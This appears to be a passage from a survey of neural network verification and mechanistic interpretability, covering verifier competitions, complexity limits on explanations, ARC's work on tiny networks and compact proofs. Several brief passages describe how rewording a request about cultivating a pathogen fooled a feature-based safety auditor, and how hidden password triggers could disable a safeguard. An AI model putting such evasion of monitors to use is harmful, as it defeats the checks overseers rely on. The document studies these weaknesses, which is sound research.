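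| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | label survives changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | label survives small changes to the picture | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

All 36 answers for traffic signs were counterexamples, and no tool proved a single specification for those networks.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every problem for a network of 138 million parameters but only three fifths of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of the reason is that the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a simple method could already prove. But transformers also contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark leaves out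 nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it could easily miss false proofs.)

Size matters more in some comparisons between similar networks. While preparing another benchmark, its author ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 pictures per network. It timed out on 6.6% of the pictures for one kind of classifier and on 14.3% for a wider version. When the specification allowed changes four times as large and the networks were trained to match, the rate was about 1.3% for both widths.

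The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and in 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

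Proofs are much harder to obtain than counterexamples. A competition entry called SuperSimple only attacks the network and bounds its layers, without splitting or a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner found, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total.

The specifications are mostly very narrow. For example, a proof might show that small changes to one photograph of a cat don't change its label, but it doesn't cover any other photograph. Some benchmarks cover every state of a system. One of these tests controllers with two to six inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its problems. Safety engineers would most like to have guarantees like these, but so far they exist mainly for systems with few inputs.

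Even a finished proof can be wrong about how a network behaves in practice. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the network can give a different answer for an input very close to a boundary. Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, another leading tool, although these counts include answers without a valid counterexample.

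### How far this is from a language model

The competition's benchmark closest to language is safeNLP. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. Both have one hidden layer of 128 units. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the specification is that the network's answer stays the same throughout a box of such inputs containing a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples for 662. However, the proofs don't cover the language model, and a counterexample is just a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any real sentence.

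Researchers have begun to verify small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a zonotope method to the complete GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. The aim is to prove that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a given text change within a small range. The paper names tighter bounds as the most direct way to widen that range.

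Neighbourhoods that leave room for synonyms are much larger. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model under synonym changes. They therefore verified GPT-2's components one layer at a time, choosing a separate range of inputs for each layer. These results would combine into a proof about the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the range verified for the next layer. They do not fit yet, and at one layer the verified range was too small by a factor of five.

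Looseness in the bounds builds up across layers. If each layer's bounds were 1.5 times too wide and the errors multiplied, the bounds would be about 130 times too wide after 12 layers and 4 × 10^17 times too wide after 100. Large language models have many more layers than GPT-2 and often thousands of times as many parameters.

Even a proof of this kind for a large model would show only that its predictions stay the same when the wording of particular texts changes. Proving that a model will never help to make a weapon would require a specification that covers every conversation, and nobody has written one.

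### Finding the part of a network that does the work

People might settle for an explanation instead of a proof. One common approach is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular ability. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many natural versions of this task are intractable even for simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help.

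For example, somebody may want the smallest set of units that gives the right answer for an input with all other units switched off. A network of 300 units has about 10^90 possible sets. Checking each set takes only one quick run, but there is no obvious way to narrow them down. Testing units one at a time can mislead. If two units do the same job, switching off either changes nothing, so both look useless, but switching off both may ruin the answer. Adding a unit to a working set can also break it if that unit suppresses another.

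Hardness results of this kind apply even when researchers can read every weight and switch off any unit. Many researchers hope this access will make artificial networks much easier to reverse-engineer than brains, but the difficulty comes from the number of combinations, which better instruments do not reduce.

Some less ambitious questions can be answered quickly. For example, a researcher can switch off units in a fixed order until the answer first changes, then restore the last one. The remaining set gives the right answer and includes at least one unit it needs to do so. This takes at most 300 runs for a network of 300 units. The set may be far from the smallest, but it could still be small enough to study. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for modest questions like this that are both tractable and useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated circuit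 search with provable guarantees, tested on vision models.

### Explaining decisions by their inputs

Another kind of explanation names the facts about an input that settled the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that could change the decision if they were different. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews how hard it is to find the smallest reasons of each kind. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple questions. It is harder still for a neural network, because even checking a proposed reason means verifying the network for every value of the other facts. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for trees and NP-hard for networks.

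Bassan and colleagues then allow reasons that hold only with a certain probability. This makes the problem harder in one way, since learning more about a case can make its outcome less certain. Suppose a bank rejects only applicants who have debts and no guarantor, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. For an applicant with debts and a guarantor, the probability of approval is 3/4 when neither fact is given, 1/2 when only the debts are given, and 1 when both are given. A method that drops facts one at a time can therefore stop too early or drop the wrong fact.

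Global explanations, which concern the model's decisions as a whole, are easier to find. Their score is averaged over all applicants. In the bank example, it is the probability that the bank treats two applicants alike if they share the given facts but are otherwise random. This is 0.625 with no facts given, 0.75 if they match on debts, and 1 if they match on both facts. Bassan and colleagues prove that extra facts never lower a global score, so dropping facts one at a time quickly produces a set from which no more can be dropped. For a fixed set of data, this is true of any model, including neural networks. The smallest possible set is harder to find, but a fast method can find one guaranteed to be within a constant factor of that size. For individual decisions, they prove that no fast method can give any such guarantee, under standard assumptions about NP.

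The fast results for neural networks rely on checking a list of recorded inputs instead of all possible ones, so the explanation, like a test, may not hold for inputs outside the list. The explanation also identifies which facts matter without describing how the network combines them. A bank's auditor could still use it to check whether an applicant's postcode had any influence, which may be all the auditor needs.

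### Why a short explanation has to be wrong somewhere

Even with unlimited computing time, an explanation can be too short to be completely right. Suppose a reader can work out every output of a model from a text. The text and a fixed program for interpreting it then form a program that computes the same function as the model, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. Any explanation shorter than that minimum minus the interpreter's length must therefore be wrong about at least one input. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, attributes a result of this kind, the "complexity gap theorem", to a 2025 paper.

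The relevant length is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour as the network, which can be far smaller than the network. The behaviour of a million-weight network that adds numbers on a clock face can be fully explained in one line. The theorem is a constraint only when the behaviour is complicated.

Cheng goes further and argues that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that no set of rules can capture. Cheng reasons that rules describing the whole model would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built from hand-written rules in the 1980s, and that expert systems are much weaker than language models. The conclusion does not follow, because the old systems were weak due to the particular rules people managed to write, and longer or better rules might do more. A model's weights, with instructions for multiplying them, are themselves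 a set of rules that captures everything the model does.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more detailed result, which they call a quadrilemma. It says that four things cannot all hold: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

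E[log₂(1/q(Y|X))] + L ≥ E[C(Y|X)].

Here X is a question, Y is a correct answer, q(Y|X) is the probability the model assigns to that answer, and L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X, and E is the average over questions and answers.

The inequality holds because the explanation can be used to compress the answers. Anyone who has it can calculate the model's probabilities, and a standard code needs only about log₂(1/q) bits for an answer to which the model gives probability q. The explanation and the encoded answers are together enough to reproduce Y from X, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program that does so. If the model predicts the answers well, the encoded answers are short, and the explanation must supply the rest of that minimum length.

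The bound is weak for ordinary questions. C(Y|X) can't be much longer than the answer, because a program can contain the answer itself. So for a 500-word reply, the bound doesn't require an explanation much longer than 500 words. The bound is stronger when X is a long list of questions. An explanation of a model that correctly answers a million unrelated factual questions must contain a million facts in some form.

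Such an explanation would be long but not necessarily incomprehensible. Suzuki and Wang require explanations to be short because people can read and remember only so much, but people can use an encyclopaedia without reading all of it. The same is true of what Flint calls comprehensible artefacts, whose parts each have their own short description. Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, which is reasonable even where their inequality is weak.

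### What it costs to be wrong somewhere

The theorems don't establish how often a short explanation is wrong, or on which inputs. Suppose a system answers yes or no to every string of 100 binary digits, and follows a simple rule except on ten strings scattered at random. Listing each exception takes 100 bits, so a perfect explanation needs about 1,000 bits more than the rule alone. Somebody who knows only the rule will be wrong about ten of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. If inputs arrive at random, these errors will almost certainly never come up, but they matter a great deal if the ten strings are passwords that turn off a safeguard, because anyone who knows the passwords can use them at will.

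Ladner and Althoff tested for this kind of weakness in a common method of explaining language models. The method uses a second network to imitate part of the model with "features", which are mostly inactive units labeled by what activates them. In one example, the most active features for a request concerned cultivating a pathogen, so a safety auditor reading them would have blocked it. After the request was slightly reworded, the most active features concerned workplace culture, and the auditor would have allowed it.

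Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording. For one such network on GPT-2, about eight or nine of the 20 remained at the worst layer after a single word was replaced with a synonym, and about two remained after the whole sentence was reworded. For a similar network on Gemma 2 2B, a more recent model from Google, the corresponding numbers were about 15 and ten.

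Some of this may be due to changes in the model's own computation, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the single-word replacements. But the researchers also measured how closely the second network imitated the model on altered inputs. The errors grew so large in later layers that the researchers doubted the features still meant anything. An explanation that is accurate on ordinary text can therefore fail on text chosen to mislead, where safety auditors most need it to be accurate.

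### How much worst cases matter

If the usual beliefs about NP are right, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every network. It does not show that most networks, or the ones people train, are hard to verify. The 3-SAT puzzle is also NP-hard, yet engineers routinely use logic solvers to check chip designs, with formulas far too large to try every combination.

When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, these solvers identify the few choices that caused it and skip every other combination that includes those few. NeuralSAT applies the same technique to the case splits used to verify a neural network.

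The competition included 100 random puzzles, half of which had a solution, with up to 100 variables each, encoded as networks in much the way described above. Trying every combination for 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 puzzles within time limits that averaged 100 seconds. This is direct evidence that the encoding behind the hardness proof can produce manageable problems, though ordinary logic solvers can easily solve random puzzles of this size.

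Some small puzzles remain hard for these solvers. One example is proving that 51 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 50 holes. This is obvious to a person, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the style of reasoning most solvers use needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A method that can count settles the question at once. So how hard a problem is to verify can depend on the kind of reasoning the verifier uses.

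How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units but the same outputs, which makes it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that in the competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems in a benchmark based on such networks, while several weaker tools solved fewer than half.

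Worst-case theorems are therefore a weak reason to give up on verifying trained networks. But the evidence for optimism comes from networks far smaller than today's language models, and mostly from specifications about small changes to one input. It is also weak evidence about networks deliberately made hard to check, and cryptographic results show that some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient test reveals.

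## How large a trained network has been fully explained?

Worst-case theorems leave open how hard it is to explain the networks that training produces. The obvious place to start is with very small ones. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into explaining another with 432 parameters and did not succeed.

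ARC's standard for explaining a network is unusually strict. It requires a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from its weights. An account of what the parts do counts only if someone can turn it into such an estimate. The estimate also has to be good, because for a network that chooses between ten positions, anyone can "deduce" an accuracy of 10% by assuming that it guesses at random. One test is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would with the same amount of computation.

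### Ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, so they read the numbers one at a time. At each step, every hidden unit multiplies the new number and every hidden unit's previous value by separate weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. At the end, the network scores each position in the list with a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with d hidden units that reads lists of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights. The smallest network has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it has 10 weights.

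In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. Call the numbers x and y. The network's hidden units can be rescaled without changing any output, so that the new number enters unit 1 with weight 1 and unit 2 with weight −1. If x is positive, the units after the second step are then

unit 1 = ReLU(y − αx), unit 2 = ReLU(γx − y),

where α and γ are the sizes of two trained weights. In this network α is at most 1 and γ is at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is v times unit 2 minus u times unit 1, where u and v are positive. That leaves three cases:

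- If y is above γx, only unit 1 is positive, so the network picks the first position. This is right, because y is then larger than x.
- If y is below αx, only unit 2 is positive, so the network picks the second position, which is also right.
- In between, both units are positive, and the difference in scores is (uα + vγ)x − (u + v)y. The network is right throughout this range only if the two coefficients are equal.

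Training made them equal to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer at a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, when it should change at the line y = x. Close to 45 degrees, a small change in slope changes the angle by half as much, so the network gets a wedge of about ½ × 1/2,048 radians wrong. Negative values of x give a second wedge of the same size. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the x–y plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore the angle of the two wedges divided by that of a full circle:

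(2 × ½ × 1/2,048) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048),

or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate that ARC measured, and it takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also shows how to build a better network by hand. If α, γ and their counterparts for negative x are all exactly 1 and the output weights are equally balanced, the middle range disappears and the network is always right.

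### Counting surprises

ARC uses a second test, called surprise accounting, to decide whether an explanation is complete. An event with probability 2^−k carries k bits of surprise, so three heads in a row carry 3 bits. The total for an explanation has two parts. One is the surprise of every fact about the weights that somebody had to check because it did not follow from anything else. The other is whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy once those facts are known. For the ten-parameter network, the account looks like this:

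| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the units, which works for any weights | 0 |
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

(The third item seems to follow from the sizes of the weights, as the cases above show, so 36 may be a fairer total.)

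An explanation is complete if its total in bits is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates, for example, is 10 bits of optimisation. If the total is larger, the explanation presents as coincidences some facts that must have a common cause. Suppose a network with ten 32-bit weights correctly answers 1,000 questions with two options each. Listing the answers would take up to 1,000 bits, but the weights can hold only 320, so the answers must be connected in some way that the list leaves out.

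ARC judges, without having measured it, that 40 bits is a plausible match for the ten-parameter network, because making the middle coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimisation. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the amount of optimisation, but the true amount could be far lower.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, takes a list of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking it region by region is still possible, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For longer lists, a region-by-region explanation would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

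ARC dealt with this by using approximate symmetries. In the ten-parameter network, for example, if the weights of the two units were exact mirror images, reversing the signs of x and y would swap the units and the answers, and the analysis for positive x would also cover negative x. The explanation would have to establish the symmetry once, but could then skip checking half the regions. In a trained network the symmetries hold only roughly, so each one the analysis uses saves work but adds some error.

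The researchers used different symmetries to produce two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, one of which took more computation than the other. Both were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks this more or less amounts to a full understanding of the network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better hand-built network, which is right 99.99% of the time.

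### Where the explanation of the 432-parameter network stops

The third network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do, at least approximately. Call the largest number so far the record, starting from zero:

- Unit 2 holds the record as it stood before the latest number.
- Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the record.
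- Unit 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the record.
- Unit 6 holds the same shortfall, but leaves out the number just before the latest one.
- Unit 1 also holds this shortfall, but leaves out the number two places before the latest one.

At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of the old values of units 2 and 4, and unit 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.9, the two units go from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7) to (1.2, 0). An induction like the ones for the adding machines shows that this works for lists of any length if the weights are exactly 1, −1 and 0, but the trained weights are only close to these values.

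For this task, it is useful to take the maximum of the list with one number left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. ARC used this fact to hand-build a network that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

The trained network has only 16 units, so it can't work exactly as the hand-built one does, and the researchers could not match most of its units to those of the hand-built one. The five units they understood have few strong connections, a property that some researchers now train for. Most of the other eleven are more densely connected. The approximations also cause more trouble for more complicated units. The analysis does not track the resulting errors, so it gives no useful figure for the accuracy.

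Sampling is hard to beat here. One run of the network takes just under 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 3 million and estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points (one standard error). ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that produces an equally precise estimate by deduction, using the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over many noisy copies of the network, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck.

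Several readers tried to explain the network. One found a simple formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest one arrived. Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the units into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". He also found that the network makes no errors if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any unit badly damaged the network's accuracy.

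Keane later used the fact that once you know which units are at zero at each step, the network reduces to a chain of multiplications. With 16 units and ten steps, there could be up to 2^160 such on-off patterns, but he found that the pattern is fairly stable after the network receives a large number. Most of this work describes activity observed by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce that activity from the weights. Keane was not sure that his analysis met the requirements.

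No solution from people or AI systems seems to have appeared by early December 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that are much more efficient than sampling, but for wide networks whose weights are random rather than selected by a search. ARC conjectures that a deductive method can always at least match sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC considers understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the network the researchers could not fully explain.

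### Larger networks that add on a clock face

Researchers have described in detail how networks far larger than 432 parameters perform modular addition, but even the best-known accounts, the "clock" and "pizza" methods, were incomplete. They established what goes into the network's middle layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. For the pizza networks, researchers had simply run the layer on every possible input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this step.

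The middle layer in these networks has 512 units and about 131,000 weights. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every unit works mainly with one frequency k, which sets how far round the circle each number lies from the next. Each unit also has its own angle φ on the input side, and its angle on the output side is almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the units is then like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each unit. The area is

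∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and φ runs over the full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Using this account, Yip and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the rectangles and the true area for all 3,481 pairs of numbers at once, in time proportional to the number of units. Depending on the frequency, the limit was 48% to 70% of the size of the area, while the actual error, found by running every pair, was 3% to 5%. The limit is loose because the proof assumes that every rectangle misses the curve by as much as the curve's steepness allows. In the trained network, gaps in one place largely cancel overlaps in another, but the researchers did not know how to calculate this efficiently. Even a limit of 48% does not prove that the network adds correctly, because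 the scores of right and wrong answers can differ by much less than that.

The work also showed that the accepted explanation was incomplete. The network was thought to use the pizza method, but the formula for that method accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while the formula for the clock method accounted for 98%. The clock formula fit better because each unit also has a weaker component at twice its main frequency. This component boosts the correct answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza method fails.

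These networks are easier to explain than their size suggests because the task is so regular. Hundreds of units perform versions of the same calculation, so one formula describes them all. Even so, every unit had matching input and output frequencies in only 100 of 151 networks trained the same way.

### Shorter proofs give looser guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of grading an explanation by what it helps to prove. They trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks use attention, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as one that is smaller by 1, so a single 63 outweighs three 62s. The networks then output the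 number with the most total weight.

There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 17 million, so a computer can run them all and find the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared this with 101 shorter kinds of proof that rely on parts of the explanation. One of them uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. The proof therefore has to check only around 64³ combinations. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation to avoid checking even these. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

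| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but the last two rows show that proofs of similar length can give very different guarantees. The guarantee also depends on how closely the explanation fits the network. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on how large each number is. The guarantee tended to be better for networks where this assumption was closer to true, although the length of the proof stayed the same.

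The main obstacle is small errors that have no known pattern. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers), and each matrix is close to a much simpler one. Replacing the whole product with a simple version causes little error, but a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind will get harder as networks get deeper, for much the same reason that verifiers' layer-by-layer bounds get looser.

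Researchers can also use compact proofs to judge between competing explanations. Two groups had published different accounts of how trained networks combine rearrangements of five objects, where doing one rearrangement and then another is equivalent to a third. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either account. Their own account, which draws on both, guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to run every input. A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee here, because the checking program has to be valid whatever explanation it receives. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same approach can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

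### Explanations that also fit untrained networks

Research on large models almost never reaches this standard. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that most current work addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Typical results locate a feature or find a circuit for one behaviour. Even if correct, these results together don't give a figure for how often the whole model is right, and they usually leave the approximation errors uncounted.

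Some of these findings may not be about the trained model. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, in which several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

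One such method is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The paper tested probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, to see if they could tell whether a film review is positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers scramble the words of a review without destroying the information in them, so a probe can still detect words like "awful". A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network to work out the sentiment.

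Other findings held up at least partly when trained models were compared with random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. In a model with 160 million parameters, probes for the location of named places already worked fairly well on the input representations, before the first layer. Random layers made the locations harder to read, and probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones.

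Incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and comparison with random networks does not solve this deeper problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. With B switched off, A alone gives every answer correctly, so a researcher could report A as the mechanism. Another could report B on equally good evidence. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out B as the whole mechanism. Forcing B to 1 rules out A in the same way. These experiments are easy to think of for two units, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments would separate the competing explanations.

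The first problem affects estimates and proofs of accuracy much less. A random network has low accuracy, so any valid lower bound on its accuracy must also be low. The second problem remains, since two different explanations might support the same bound.

### What a partial explanation can do

Many researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations and instead judge an explanation by how useful it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this view but insists that useful explanations still need proper statistical tests. One application it cites is probes that detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. Such a detector only has to catch personal information reliably, even if it doesn't reveal how the model works or pass the random-network test. The evidence for its reliability is its record on test cases, which has the usual limits of testing.

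Partial explanations could be most valuable for failures too rare to find by testing. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure, while roughly estimating the rate from the network's weights might take far less work. ARC is more interested in this use than in understanding for its own sake, and expects that even partial success could bring practical benefits.

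Small networks provide some direct evidence that a partial explanation can be useful. ARC understood only five of the 16 units in its 432-parameter network, but the idea behind them was enough to build a larger network by hand that makes about a fifth as many errors. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the proof that checks combinations of three numbers uses only a little of the explanation, but it still guarantees 95% accuracy with about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run the network on every list.

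## Does every regularity in a network have an explanation that can be found?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not explain their 432-parameter network, but they still believe that an explanation exists. *A computational no-coincidence principle* sets out their reasoning, which starts from the way mathematicians believe some claims without proof. For example, they believe that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, argues that such beliefs are justified because nobody can see any reason for one digit to be more common than another, and without a reason an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. He proposes as a general principle that when such a coincidence does occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

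The reason for a regularity does not have to be a proof. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why, but their proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The coin-toss argument about Antihydra also gives a reason but not a proof.

A network with random weights almost never does a task well, so by this standard a trained network that does is an outrageous coincidence too. Training explains how the network got its weights, but not how those weights do the task. If Gowers's principle applies to networks, something in the weights must explain how they do it.

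### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC stated a version of it for reversible circuits. These are built from simple gates that can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

This property would be extremely rare if circuits scrambled their inputs at random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a probability of 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is

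(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 5, about 32 of the 1,024 inputs should give such an output, and the probability that none does is roughly one in 100 trillion. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a checking program V exists that takes a circuit and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

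- For every circuit C that has the property, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Advice that points out the unchanged bits raises the probability of the property from almost nothing to 37% but doesn't prove it. V must still accept this advice, because some of these circuits have the property for no further reason.

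If V could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that every 3-SAT puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt.

To refute the conjecture, somebody would have to show that every fast checker either rejects some circuits that have the property, whatever the advice, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits when given the right advice. A single strange circuit would not be enough, since a checker could have that circuit built in. A refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, because the conjecture is true if they are equal. Proving the conjecture may be impossible, since ARC doubts that anyone could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. The evidence is therefore more likely to be informal, such as a natural family of circuits that have the property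 for no reason anyone can find. ARC writes that it may lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture is false.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that good advice exists. People might not be able to find that advice, and it need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

### Wide random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are not much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed using wide networks with random weights instead. The probability calculation works only if a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when this is true.

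It depends on the rule that each unit applies to its total. The rule must be nonlinear, and its average output must be zero when the total comes from a standard bell curve. ReLU's average is too high because it never gives a negative output. With ReLU, two different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, until a deep network gives almost the same output for both. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output solves the problem. The S-shaped function tanh needs no adjustment because it is symmetric about zero.

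One version of the conjecture is about tanh networks that take n values, each 1 or −1, and produce n outputs. In it, the supposedly rare property is that no input makes every output negative, but random networks often have this property. There are 2^n possible inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n), so on average one input does. If different inputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input. A checker that has to accept all of those networks cannot reject 99% of random networks. Applying the property to only half of the outputs would fix this, because about 2^(n/2) inputs would then make them all negative on average, and networks with no such input would be extremely rare.

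Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits. This second inference is weak, because a handful of unexplainable networks of each size could refute the conjecture, and training might never produce any of them.

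### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more practical goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, an estimate deduced from a network's structure can be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

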